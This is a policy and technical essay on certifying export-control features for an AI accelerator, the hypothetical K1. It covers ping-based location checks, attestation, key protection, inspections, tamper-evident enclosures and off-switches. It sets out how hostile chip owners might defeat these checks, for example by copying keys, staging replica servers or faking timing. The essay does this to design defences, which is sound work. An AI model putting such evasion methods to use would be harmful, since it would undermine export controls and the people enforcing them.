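Industry reviews can cover the quality of the code, which the formal standards often miss. Under the Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. programme, approved security companies review a manufacturer's firmware and publish a short report tied to the version they examined. A reviewer might find that the K1's correctly signed firmware contains a mistake that lets the owner forge a reply. Caliptra, from the same organisation, is an open design for a root of trust that manufacturers can build into their chips. Outsiders would be able to inspect that part of the chip's design, but each manufacturer could still make mistakes when putting it into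 silicon.

### Taking apart "this K1 is in Malaysia"

If BIS uses a signed reply from one of the 5,000 K1s to conclude that the chip is in Malaysia, that conclusion depends on five things, and no single certificate covers them all.

Each K1's private key must exist only inside that K1. FIPS 140-3 and Common Criteria can provide evidence that the key would be hard to extract, but the owner doesn't need to extract it if somebody copied it at the factory. Both AMD certificates carry a caveat that they give no assurance of the minimum security of keys loaded from outside the module. If the K1's maker generated keys on a factory computer and loaded them into the chips, a similar certificate would not show whether copies remained on that computer. A Common Criteria evaluation could include factory security, but it would be better to design the K1 to generate its own key and never release it.

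The chip's firmware must report accurately. SP 800-193 describes how to keep unauthorised firmware out, SPDM can carry the firmware measurements, and a S.A.F.E. reviewer can look for mistakes in the code. Together they give reasonably strong assurance against an attacker working over a network. BIS would still need the kind of physical attack testing that a demanding Common Criteria evaluation includes to cover attackers with physical access to the chip.

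In a ping-based check, the server measures how long the reply takes, so its clock matters more than the K1's. A certified module could protect the server's keys, but BIS would also have to know that the clock was accurate, that the server was at its stated location, and that the people running it were honest. NIST is well equipped to help with accurate timing, which is an ordinary measurement problem. The other two conditions depend on inspections and good management. Features such as a time-limited operating licence would also need a trustworthy clock in the chip, which is partly why Petrie and Aarne include timekeeping among their goals.

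The public key identifies a K1, but not its owner. Linking the two requires an ownership record like the one CSET wants a single body to keep. None of these standards covers creating such a record or checking whether the owner it names is a shell company.

Even if everything else works, a reply to the server shows only that something with the right key responded within a certain time. Working out which country the chip is in requires a method for relating response time to distance and a limit on acceptable error, and none of these standards includes either.

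| Part of the claim | Existing standards that help | What they could establish | What they would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret key unique to the chip | FIPS 140-3, Common Criteria | The key is hard to extract, to a stated level | Whether a more capable attacker, or someone at the factory, has a copy |
| Firmware that answers honestly | SP 800-193, SPDM, S.A.F.E. | The design rejects unauthorised firmware, reports measurements and has had a code review | Whether the owner has defeated the checks physically |
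| A trusted clock and server | FIPS 140-3, for the server's keys | The server's keys have protection | The clock's accuracy, the server's location and its operator's honesty |
| A record tying the chip to its owner | None | — | Who bought the chip, who has it now and who is using it |
| A conclusion about place | None | — | Whether the reply is good evidence that the chip is in Malaysia |

The table could make the existing standards look more complete than they are, because the certificates in its first three rows might cover different parts of a device. One laboratory might have tested the K1's key store, while a reviewer read the firmware of its main controller. If the controller could make the key store sign any message, an attacker might exploit the connection between the two certified parts without altering either. A new protection profile should therefore cover the whole path from the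 server's query to the signed reply.

### A certified design and a chip in its owner's hands

A more basic limit of all these schemes is that a certificate covers a defined component against defined attacks, whereas BIS needs to know about a particular chip that has spent months in a building its owner controls. Thales' *FIPS 140 certifications* explains that the validated module may be only part of the product a customer buys, such as a cryptographic card inside a server. The certified part of the K1 might be a tiny fraction of the chip, while the export licence concerns all of it.

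The owner may also control the conditions on which the certificate depends. AMD's Turin certificate applies "when operated in approved mode", meaning the owner has configured the module as the certificate requires (details in AMD 2025). A hostile operator might choose another mode because the certificate doesn't cover it. BIS would need either a chip that can't leave the approved mode or a reliable way to check which mode it is in.

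Deployed chips can also change without anyone tampering with them. NVIDIA warned customers that a repair procedure for some of its chips could make them fail attestation. The procedure permanently switches off faulty memory channels, which alters the physical measurements that the checks use. Older driver software didn't recognise the new measurements and reported a mismatch.

If the same thing happened to 50 K1s in Malaysia, BIS would see 50 suspicious results, and the operator would blame routine repairs. The operator might well be telling the truth, but if BIS routinely accepted that explanation, a smuggler could use it too. A useful export standard would have to specify how the maker records repairs, how quickly it updates the reference values, and what evidence an owner must provide when a chip fails.

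A successful check also gives only partial reassurance, because the certificate is based on tests of samples that the maker supplied. It can support the judgement that copying a K1's key would be difficult, but someone would have to inspect the chips again to find out whether this operator has since managed it.

An inspector could do some of this without repeating the laboratory's work. Suppose the operator has sent 1,000 of its 5,000 K1s to China and is using cheap devices in Malaysia, loaded with copies of those chips' keys, to answer remote checks for them. Every check would pass. If an inspector asked to see ten chips chosen at random from BIS's record, the chance that at least one was missing would be about 89%. The operator might show a different K1 with a false label, so the inspector would also have to make each chip sign a new message while disconnected from the network.

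## Could a laboratory test a chip's claim about its location?

Existing standards cover the K1's key and firmware, but not the last step of inferring from the chip's response time that it is in Malaysia. That inference relies on the speed of light, so a laboratory can check much of it with a clock. It is harder to reproduce a real network in a laboratory, or to predict what a hostile owner will do.

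### From a reply to a distance

When a server in Johor, in southern Malaysia, checks one of the 5,000 K1s, four things happen:

1. The server sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and notes the time.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server notes the time again and uses the matching public key to check the signature.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance the chip could be from it.

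Most AI chips can't answer a location check alone, so an ordinary processor in the same machine handles the network connection and relays the messages. An IAPS design note, which draws on interviews with seven professors, warns that this processor must only relay signed replies and have no way to generate them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that the exchange doesn't expose the data the chip is processing.

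The fourth step uses one formula:

largest distance = signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling out and back. In ordinary optical fibre, signals travel at about 200,000 km per second, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds and processing takes almost none of that, the K1 is at most 1,000 km away at fibre speed, or 1,500 km at vacuum speed. It is usually much closer, because internet traffic takes detours. In an example from IAPS, a packet from Moscow to New York travelled 11,050 km instead of the direct 7,500 km.

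The stricter test assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, which no connection can exceed. Radio and laser links can be faster than ordinary fibre, so if the test assumed fibre speed, an owner with a fast enough connection could make a chip look closer than it is. However, the stricter test fails more chips whose stated location is true. After some experiments with real ping times, IAPS thought this might happen in more than half of cases.

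The failure rate should be much lower where servers are close to the chips. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province to Johor, is almost 2,000 km away, so even at the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal would need about 13 milliseconds to get there and back. A server in Johor with a 10-millisecond limit would rule out Hainan, and a K1 in the same city as the server should easily meet that limit. But Bangkok and Ho Chi Minh City are also within the 1,500 km that a signal could travel and return in 10 milliseconds. The test would therefore show that the chip wasn't in China, which is all Huizenga's June 2026 text requires, but not that it was in Malaysia.

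The server can't measure the chip's processing time separately from the signal's travel time. If a laboratory found that the K1 took 4 milliseconds to sign a reply, the server might subtract 4 milliseconds from every round trip. An owner who got the chip to sign in 1 millisecond would gain 3 milliseconds, enough to hide 450 km of distance at the speed of light in a vacuum. Subtracting only the shortest time that anyone could achieve, or nothing at all, is safer but produces a larger circle.

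A slow reply proves very little about where a chip is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence" because whoever runs the machine can add delay but can't reduce the time that light needs. A K1 that takes 40 milliseconds to reply might be in Johor behind a congested link or in Shanghai. IAPS therefore suggests a hard limit on reply time, beyond which regulators would treat a forbidden location as possible.

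### Tokyo, Shanghai and the choice of speed

IAPS illustrated the method in 2024 with two imaginary chips and real ping times between data centres. In the example, a Japanese company bought both chips, and the nearest trusted server was in Osaka. The company installed the first chip in Tokyo, where a one-way message to Osaka took an average of 4.665 milliseconds. A signal in fibre can travel at most 933 km in that time, so the chip could not be in China. The company resold the second chip to a buyer in Shanghai, where a message took 24.24 milliseconds. That is long enough for a signal to travel 4,848 km, so the chip could be in China, and IAPS considered an investigation warranted.

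The two results are comfortably far apart. But under the stricter test, the Tokyo chip's limit grows to about 1,400 km, and Shanghai is only about 1,360 km from Osaka. The test could no longer rule out Shanghai, so the chip would fail even though it really is in Tokyo. A server in Tokyo would fix this, so a certifier that required the test to use the speed of light in a vacuum would also have to require nearby servers. IAPS expected several dozen servers to be enough for the whole world, concentrated in East Asia, parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe, but the stricter test might need more.

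### Trials on real hardware

Avellar reports that a rudimentary version of the check has worked on Nvidia's H100. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* describes Nvidia's own version, optional software that measures delays in communicating with the company's servers. A company official said its precision would be comparable to that of other internet-based services. Nvidia announced the tool, called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Customers who choose to install such software have little reason to deceive it, so their experience won't reveal much about how well it resists attack.

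Alpay and Alpay have published more detailed measurements. They rented Nvidia chips in the cloud and timed replies to public measuring points around the world. In their first attempt, 30 of 48 points returned a timing, and the tightest distance limit was 3,168 km. The timings excluded New York and Mumbai but could not, on their own, distinguish the claimed site, Sofia, from Reykjavik.

For a B200, one of Nvidia's recent data-centre chips, Alpay and Alpay used 169 measuring points. The nearest point received a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, so the machine had to be within 79 km of it. Together, the measurements placed the machine within 44 km of the data centre where the cloud company said it was. An older V100 had no usable point so close, so the result was less precise, at 270 km. For both chips, the timings ruled out all 11 false locations that the researchers tried.

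These results are good when operators are honest, and they suggest that precision depends mostly on how close the servers are. However, the measuring points timed replies from the computer that housed the chip, and the chip itself did not sign them. Alpay and Alpay tied the location to a particular chip by separately measuring its memory timing, but they present the method as suitable for cooperative operators, which smugglers would not be.

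The IAPS design note cites research that achieved a median location error below 100 km in Europe with 80 servers, and similar precision in the United States with 450. A median is not enough for a certificate, because half of the estimates were worse and BIS would need to know by how much. In regions with less developed networks, internet providers may also send domestic traffic through another country, so the K1 would need a trial in Malaysia itself.

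*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the method would take two to four years to be ready, and rates its feasibility as high and its precision as relatively low. Avellar includes it among methods that could be in place in about a year. The estimates may differ partly because they assume different opponents. A treaty check would have to convince rival governments, while an export check can be useful even if it catches only careless smugglers.

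### A test plan for the K1

Only ping-based checks and physical inspections met all four of CSET's criteria (verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability). According to Tavenner's interview with Feldgoise, video inspections, mail-in inspections and inventory software fell short on security, as did geolocation methods that rely on satellites or on the networks a chip connects to. Some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

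CSET's criteria are useful for choosing a method, but a laboratory testing one product needs narrower questions, each with a pass mark. The table sketches a test plan for the K1, using illustrative numbers.

| Test | What the laboratory does | Possible pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Timing accuracy | Puts K1s at surveyed sites up to 2,000 km from a server, uses several internet providers, and repeats the check at different hours for a month | The calculated limit is never shorter than the true distance |
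| False alarms | Runs honest K1s under full load in Malaysian data centres | Fewer than one false alarm per 100,000 chips in each round |
| Key protection | Gives an attack team samples, equipment, design documents and a fixed budget | Nobody copies a key within six months |
| Firmware updates | Tries to install new, outdated and altered versions | The chip accepts only current, signed firmware, and its processing time stays within the certified range |
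| Server failure | Switches off some servers and makes others report false times | The system returns "no result" instead of a pass or an alarm |

The laboratory could do part of the timing test indoors, because 200 km of coiled fibre adds the same 2 milliseconds to a round trip as 200 km of buried cable. Only a field trial would reveal congestion and unusual routes. To reduce their effect, the IAPS design note recommends taking about 20 measurements in a row and having the server use the shortest, since congestion can only add time.

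The note also suggests a way to get smaller circles than those calculated from the speed of light. The servers would ping each other over known distances, and the operator would draw a curve of maximum distance for each delay, set so that about 95% of the measurements stay under it. The curve is useful for finding suspicious chips, but it would be unwise to clear a chip on that basis alone, because in about one measurement in 20 the true distance would exceed the supposed maximum even if nobody cheated.

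Key protection is on the list because the formula gives the distance to whatever device signed the reply, even if that is another device with a copy of the chip's key.

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead of a stored key. Their program makes parts of the chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed serves as a fingerprint. In a test on 24 rented H200s, one run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and using the better match from two runs identified it every time.

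The method is not ready to replace keys. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, and a 1% variation in that time is equivalent to 2,900 km at fibre speed. Picking one chip out of a million is also much harder than picking one out of 24. Tee and Happel say they still need to test whether fingerprints stay stable as chips age, move and change temperature, and whether an attacker could imitate them.

Firmware can affect both security and timing. If an update made the K1 sign replies 2 milliseconds faster and the server kept subtracting the old processing time, the calculated distance limit would be 300 km too short at vacuum speed. The laboratory would have to repeat the timing test for each new firmware version and check that an owner couldn't reinstall an old version with a known flaw. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expresses doubt that the H100's protection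 against such reinstallation is secure enough and suggests that new chips could be necessary. In that case, some existing products might fail in a way that no update could fix.

Servers that send false data are more dangerous than servers that stop working. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the servers could shift the estimated location by about 700 km. The test should therefore include both false data and outages. The requirement should also limit how long a chip can stay at "no result", because an owner could otherwise use a permanent outage to conceal the chip's location.

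### What the numbers could prove

If the laboratory ran 3,000 independent trials without a failure, it could say with 95% confidence that the failure rate under those conditions was below about 0.1%. If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 trials would be only about 5%. The upper limit at this confidence level is roughly three divided by the number of trials, provided none fail.

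The trials have to be independent, though, and 3,000 pings from one K1 on a quiet afternoon are not. They share a chip, a cable and a network provider, so whatever keeps the first ping from failing probably keeps the rest from failing too. A convincing test would vary all three and run for weeks.

Testing a chip's location check under ordinary conditions would reveal little about whether it can withstand an attack. A hostile owner would look for a condition in which the check fails and create it deliberately. Someone who knows how to trigger a flaw that would appear by chance once in a billion trials could exploit it on every attempt. More ordinary trials would not help much, and the laboratory would do better to spend the money on a stronger attack team.

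Repeated trials are much more informative about false alarms, because honest owners aren't choosing the conditions. With a million chips abroad, even a 0.1% false-alarm rate would produce 1,000 false leads per round of checks. Weekly rounds would produce 52,000 a year, while BIS makes only about 1,500 end-user checks a year.

The pass mark in the table would reduce this to fewer than ten per round. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, the laboratory would need about 300,000 clean trials. A thousand chips replying once an hour would complete that many in 12.5 days, but far fewer of the trials would be independent.

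Repeating suspicious checks should also help. The IAPS design note proposes flagging a chip only if the bad readings persist for hours or days. If errors were independent, requiring two bad readings in a row would cut 1,000 false leads to one. But a bad route can last for weeks, so the improvement would be smaller. Errors will also come in groups. One faulty connection in Johor could trigger alarms for all 5,000 K1s, though BIS would have only one problem to investigate.

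Whether 1,000 false leads are tolerable depends on how many chips are in the wrong place. If 2,000 of the million were, and the check caught half of them, half of all leads would be genuine. If only 20 were, BIS would have to go through about 1,010 leads to find ten diverted chips.

### Servers, records and visits

A laboratory could certify the K1's design once, including how it signs replies, the shortest time it needs to do so, and which firmware it accepts. The servers and the chip records need continuing audits because errors can arise in them at any time.

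A measuring point's registered location can be wrong. In Alpay and Alpay's B200 trial, one of the 169 measuring points reported a reply too fast to be physically possible if the point was where its operator had registered it. The registered location was evidently wrong, and Alpay and Alpay discarded the measurement because it conflicted with the other 168. An export system with only two or three servers near a data centre might not notice such an error. If a server that BIS believed to be in Johor were in southern China, the system could clear chips it should have flagged. An auditor would have to visit the servers and check their clocks, whoever runs them.

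Auditors would also have to check the records of where each chip should be. Owners legitimately disconnect chips for repair, storage or resale, and would report this under the IAPS design note. Avellar points out that the location check works only once a chip is installed and connected, so it can't detect diversion on the way to the data centre. A K1 that disappeared between the factory and Johor would never send its first reply, so the record should include a date by which BIS expects that reply.

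Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another kind of check, in which systems in the same place keep confirming that their neighbours are still there. This could reveal that 1,000 K1s had left the hall, but not where they had gone.

When a chip stops responding, only an inspection can determine whether it is broken, in a storeroom or in another country. Inspectors can also be deceived. US prosecutors allege that the defendants in the Super Micro case staged non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, for an inspection. Avellar recommends that inspectors confirm that equipment works and check the labels for signs of tampering.

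A cheaper alternative is for BIS to pick chips at random and have their owners send them in. Avellar rates this as highly effective, provided that owners have only 24 to 48 hours to ship a chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. CSET excludes mail-in inspections on security grounds. A short deadline makes it harder to fetch a chip from abroad, but staff at these offices would have to recognise replicas and swapped serial numbers, which would be difficult for them.

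### Is it worth the money?

In 2024 IAPS estimated that a location system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar gives higher figures of under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. For a million chips, the servers would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year, which is trivial compared with the price of an AI chip. Neither estimate appears to include the cost of investigating false leads.

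CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Its researchers compared ping-based checks with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar. That result is stronger than the other estimates suggest. Grunewald's estimate for inspecting a million chips was close to the bottom of Avellar's range for servers, although CSET's conclusion would gain support if visits cost more than he assumed.

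The number of scenarios should not inspire too much confidence, because each is a combination of assumptions rather than an observation of smugglers. A ping-based system looks like very good value if few owners can deceive it and very poor value if many can. Nobody has published a test in which a well-funded team tried to defeat the check on a current AI chip, so there is little evidence about which assumption is right.

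CSET expects the checks to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but says their net value is limited by significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

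## Do security experts think the features could earn a meaningful certificate?

Evidence that a company can build a location check, or that a laboratory can measure how well it works, doesn't show that the check would survive a year in a hostile owner's building. People arguing about chip security often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the others.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes software that researchers trained to recognise when a data centre is training an AI model, using signs such as power consumption and network traffic. The software was right 95% of the time across ten types of model, but nobody had systematically tested it on users who disguised their training as other work. A certificate for the K1 would have to cover owners who try to hide what they are doing.

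### Can chipmakers build the features?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group for US chip companies that includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the Act, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises the interview, quotes his recollection of their reaction: "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not reply when the magazine asked about Foster's account.

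Foster wants the bill to pass, so this account alone shouldn't settle much, though he is a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reports that independent experts agreed that the technology for tracking chips is readily available and that Nvidia's products already contain much of it. The Center for AI Safety quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop".

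That mostly answers the objection that the technology is "potentially infeasible", at least for ping-based checks. A better objection is that they are untested. In a letter, technology and semiconductor trade associations argued that the technology must be "validated at a global deployment scale" before the Act can take effect. The Center for AI Safety calls this a Catch-22, since nobody can validate a system on that scale without deploying it. The Center is right, and Commerce could start with a few thousand chips in one region. But even a worldwide trial would mostly involve honest customers, so it would show how often the check fails by accident and reveal very little about the hardest question, which is how often someone could make it fail on purpose.

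Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reviewed the published research in April 2026 and rated 20 ways of governing AI hardware by how feasible they are to build. "Near-term" means a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means nobody has a clear route to building it. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. The table gives the ratings for the features that matter most to export control.

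| Feature | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Near-term, in software | Requires R&D, in hardware with strong tamper resistance |
| Remote attestation | Near-term, using features already on sale | Requires R&D, if it must resist a state with physical access |
| Limits on connecting chips | Near-term, as outside limits on the size of a cluster | Speculative, as a limit built into the chip |
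| Operating licences and off-switches | — | Requires R&D |
| Metering computation on the chip | — | Requires R&D |

In the first two rows, the feature does the same job in both versions, but it moves from "near-term" to "requires R&D" because it must withstand a stronger attacker. Metering is similar. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track how much computation it does, but its designers meant them for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a meter that a hostile owner would want to falsify.

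Foster, Nvidia and the experts Reuters interviewed discussed whether companies could build a tracking system. Most of the people who have written about hostile owners are researchers in hardware security and AI policy. Their answers depend on how much the owner would spend on an attack and how much it fears discovery. CNAS's minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings differ in the same two ways.

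### An owner with a reputation to protect

CNAS's minimally adversarial owner spends little and badly wants to avoid discovery. Suppose the 5,000 K1s in Malaysia belong to a large cloud company that has more American chips on order. Some of its managers might be tempted to send a few hundred K1s to an unauthorised customer, but the company is unlikely to hire a laboratory to take them apart.

Ansari expects commercial attackers of this kind to work mostly through software and firmware. They might load altered firmware where the start-up checks are weak, or look for a mistake in the code that checks a licence. Signed firmware, a protected start-up process and a root of trust can in principle counter these attacks, and high-end chips such as the H100 have all three in some form. A laboratory can test these defences with familiar methods. The K1 could therefore probably earn a meaningful certificate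 without waiting for new hardware, provided the certificate named this setting.

The key would still have to be in the chip. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* warns that monitoring without a basis in hardware can be undermined in many cheap ways. That is a good reason not to certify a monitoring program that the customer installs on an ordinary server, however well it performs. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are working on an approach between these two. Their software runs on the processors that manage AI chips, and protected areas of those processors verify it.

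Avellar counts a location check as effective if it makes evasion more costly, and so rates ping-based checks as highly effective while also saying that owners can evade them. A modest extra cost may be enough to deter a cloud company with much to lose. But an official who read "highly effective" on a certificate might think that testers had tried and failed to defeat the check, even though nobody had yet asked them to do so.

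Certificates for this setting would also need an expiry date. Ansari recalls that researchers found one serious flaw after another in Intel's SGX, a protected area inside the company's processors. SGX is a close precedent because Intel designed it to keep secrets even from whoever ran the machine. Updates can fix some such flaws, but if someone breaks a cryptographic method built into the silicon, the only remedy is a new chip. A certificate with no expiry date would encourage BIS to keep trusting the old chip.

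### An owner who cheats in secret

A covertly adversarial owner spends much more but still fears discovery. CNAS thought tamper-evident chips could be secure enough against such an owner if someone inspected them occasionally.

The reasoning comes from a cryptography result by Aumann and Lindell, which the LessWrong essay *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* applies to AI agreements. Cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of getting caught multiplied by the resulting loss exceeds the expected gain. So a protection that fails fairly often can still deter people.

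For example, suppose a K1 sells for $10,000 more in China than in Malaysia, so an operator could gain $10 million by diverting 1,000 of them. If discovery would cost a large cloud company $500 million in lost business, a 2% chance of detection would cancel the gain. A front company with $1 million in assets would still profit even if it were certain to lose everything, unless its owners also feared prison. The same seals and laboratory report would therefore deter the cloud company but not the front company. BIS would have to assess the buyer as well as the certificate, and could perhaps give small companies more to lose by asking for a deposit.

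Research up to 2026 indicates that the protected computing areas of commercial chips do not reliably withstand a skilled attacker with physical access to the hardware, so a certificate that relies on them means little unless the evaluation included physical attacks. Ansari notes that sophisticated physical attacks are generally out of scope for confidential computing, the industry's term for using these protected areas. RAND's 2024 paper, which Ansari quotes, found that the security features on existing chips "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

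This doesn't mean the manufacturers did poor work. They designed the features for cloud computing, where customers share machines in a guarded building and want protection from each other and from the cloud company's software. An export certificate would rely on the same features in a building that the attacker controls.

Ansari thinks well-funded private groups could carry out selective physical attacks and could buy the tools for side-channel and voltage attacks. Ansari also argues that physical protection needn't be perfect as long as defeating it costs more than obeying the rules. This suggests that the K1 should pass only if an attack costs more per chip, including the chips it ruins, than the owner gains from diversion. Suppose the owner gains $10,000 per chip, and a team spends $2 million to learn a method that then costs $500 per chip. Diverting 1,000 K1s would cost $2,500 each, so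 the K1 should fail.

Another response is to depend less on the chip. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system for rivals who need to check each other's AI work. Engineers could in principle build it from off-the-shelf components and add it to existing hardware. Guards, access controls and inspections would ensure that the monitoring devices were correctly wired. The system would never rely on tamper-evident seals and signing keys alone.

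This would mean certifying the building rather than the chip for much of the process. That might suit an agreement between two governments over a few enormous data centres, but it is a lot to ask of a Malaysian operator with 5,000 K1s, whose audits might otherwise consist of four visits a year. Still, the paper identifies a sensible rule for export certificates too, which is that BIS should not accept a seal or a signed reply as sufficient evidence when one successful attack could falsify it.

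### Enclosures that can disable a chip

New hardware might make the chip more trustworthy in a building controlled by someone hostile. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design that would combine a sealed enclosure with a second processor. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work.

On a K1 built this way, the enclosure would hold the AI chip, its memory and a "guarantee processor". All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could encrypt the data, sign statements about it and apply rules. For instance, it might confirm that a training run had used less than an agreed amount of computation without revealing the exact figure. If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger the deletion of the secret keys. The same system could also blow many microscopic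 fuses, making the AI chip permanently useless to a smuggler.

The design would also make certification easier. The guarantee processor could be small, standardised and open source, so evaluators could examine all its logic without asking the K1's maker for the whole chip's plans. If several companies used the same processor and enclosure, much of the evaluation would carry over between products. Evaluators would still have to check how each company had connected the parts, since a path around the guarantee processor would make it ineffective.

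Ansari points out that a single guarantee processor is a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much sending all of a chip's traffic through it would reduce performance. A false alarm could also destroy an honest customer's hardware. Petrie and Aarne's design goals include rare false alarms and compatibility with normal cooling. As a rough guide, they would tolerate an added cost of 1–2% in ordinary use, or 5% if regulations required it. On a $25,000 chip, 5% is $1,250, which would have to cover the enclosure, the sensors and the second processor.

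*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), also by Petrie, takes nearly the opposite approach and proposes scattering thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of logic that the chip needs. Each block would count down an allowance and stop its logic at zero unless it received a new signed licence. An attacker who disabled one block would still have to deal with the others.

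Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari doubts that the blocks could stay that small once designers added protection against voltage disturbances and leaking signals. That criticism is fair, but even blocks three times the size would use only 1.5% of the transistors. The design work is probably the greater difficulty, because the maker would have to put the blocks throughout its most valuable product and then show that none could fail by accident.

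Petrie, Aarne and their co-authors are confident that some version of their enclosure design is technically feasible, but they add that early versions may have to compromise on security. A certifier should therefore expect the first enclosures to work as designed and still fail a demanding attack test.

### How long would the hardware take?

In January 2024 CNAS estimated that leading firms could achieve adequate security with 18 months to four years of technical work. It considered hardware security the main difficulty, especially making chips tamper-evident and tamper-proof, and thought the remaining functions needed only moderate development.

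If the firms had started when CNAS published its report, they would have finished between July 2025 and January 2028. The earlier date has passed, but most of what has appeared in public is software. This includes the simple location check on the H100 and Nvidia's own version, which Avellar says will reportedly debut on its Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. These products fit the first stage of CNAS's plan, in which firmware updates would bring early controls to exported chips while engineers worked on stronger hardware. They don't show that the estimate for the stronger hardware was right, because no leading firm appears to have announced a serious attempt to build it.

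Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add new hardware to all leading designs, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for the most advanced AI work. If manufacturers began in January 2027, the changeover would finish between about September 2030 and late 2034. A certificate could be useful earlier, since BIS could apply it to each new sale, but smugglers would keep trading the older chips for as long as those were worth having.

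Adding an enclosure to finished chips could be faster and would need less help from chip designers. But an attacker might find the added parts easier to separate from the chip, and someone could divert chips before they were enclosed. The certificate for a retrofitted K1 would have to cover both the product and the workshop that installed the enclosure.

### An owner who doesn't mind getting caught

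In CNAS's openly adversarial setting, a military laboratory with smuggled K1s could spend very large sums and ignore the consequences of discovery. It would have no reason to forge a reply to a location check, because it could disconnect the chips and let BIS conclude that they were gone. Even a perfect location feature would only alert BIS. A certificate could matter here only if it covered a feature that stopped the chip from working.

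Experts are most doubtful about those features. Ansari finds no working prototype of a hardware off-switch and quotes another research team calling remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative". In a 2024 paper, RAND called for more research on whether such mechanisms could stay secure in an adversary's hands. O'Gara and colleagues, who include academic researchers and drew on an interdisciplinary workshop, found that the field still needs robust protection against tampering, which states might attempt.

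Ansari is more hopeful than this about defending against governments. A state can edit a chip's circuits or probe them directly in a specialised laboratory, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would not be worth the cost. Ansari therefore recommends tamper-evidence, meaning that if a government attacks its own chips, inspectors should be able to find out later. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs that a country has interfered with nuclear material or equipment.

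This works for a government that has signed an agreement and wants to appear to keep it. Such a government is a covert adversary with a large budget. The laboratory with smuggled K1s has signed nothing, so only Ansari's argument about scale applies to it. It might unlock a few dozen K1s and find the next thousand too expensive, but a flaw in the licence-checking logic that all K1s share would remove that obstacle.

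A state might also interfere with the K1 before it reached its owner. Ansari considers this the more serious threat from governments, because a weakness inserted during design, manufacture or packaging could affect an entire production run. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) surveyed the available defences in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*. They found that no single technique protects the process sufficiently, and they recommend layering several.

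This means a certifier can infer less about the product from the samples it tests. A laboratory might examine 20 K1s thoroughly and find nothing wrong, yet a later batch could contain an altered circuit that reveals the private key to anyone who sends the right message. The certificate would have to cover factory controls and tests of chips from later batches, which would reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

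None of these researchers presents today's chips as ready for an openly hostile state. For now, it would be sensible to exclude that setting explicitly from the certificate, so that nobody could cite a K1's success in Malaysia to argue for selling it to a military customer.

### Could the features make chips less secure?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a non-profit policy group, objects that governance features would add vulnerabilities to the chips, putting honest owners at risk. The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety replies that the features would use functions the chips already have. It says on its campaign page that chips already report their temperature and power use, and that adding location to this data would require "minimal technical change".

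The reply is mostly convincing for a ping-based check. The K1 already holds the key, and the exchange doesn't touch the customer's data. The check would need some new code, which can contain mistakes, but a laboratory can look for them in the usual way. The added servers and the list of chip locations are probably a bigger worry than the chip.

The reply is much weaker for operating licences. Under a scheme RAND described, an AI chip whose licence expired would fall to 1% of its normal performance, so a day's work would take more than three months. Anyone who could block the licences, or who stole the key that signs them, could do this to every customer at once. Many chips may already contain the parts such a scheme needs, but giving an outsider the power to stop them would be new.

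Petrie, Aarne and their co-authors deal with part of this problem by separating the system that destroys a chip after tampering from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger the destruction remotely. But they also suggest that the guarantee processor could block any chip that had not installed a firmware update for, say, three months. Whoever signed the updates could shut down a data centre by withholding them. They suggest that several governments could share control over the rules, which might reassure buyers but would give attackers more organisations to target.

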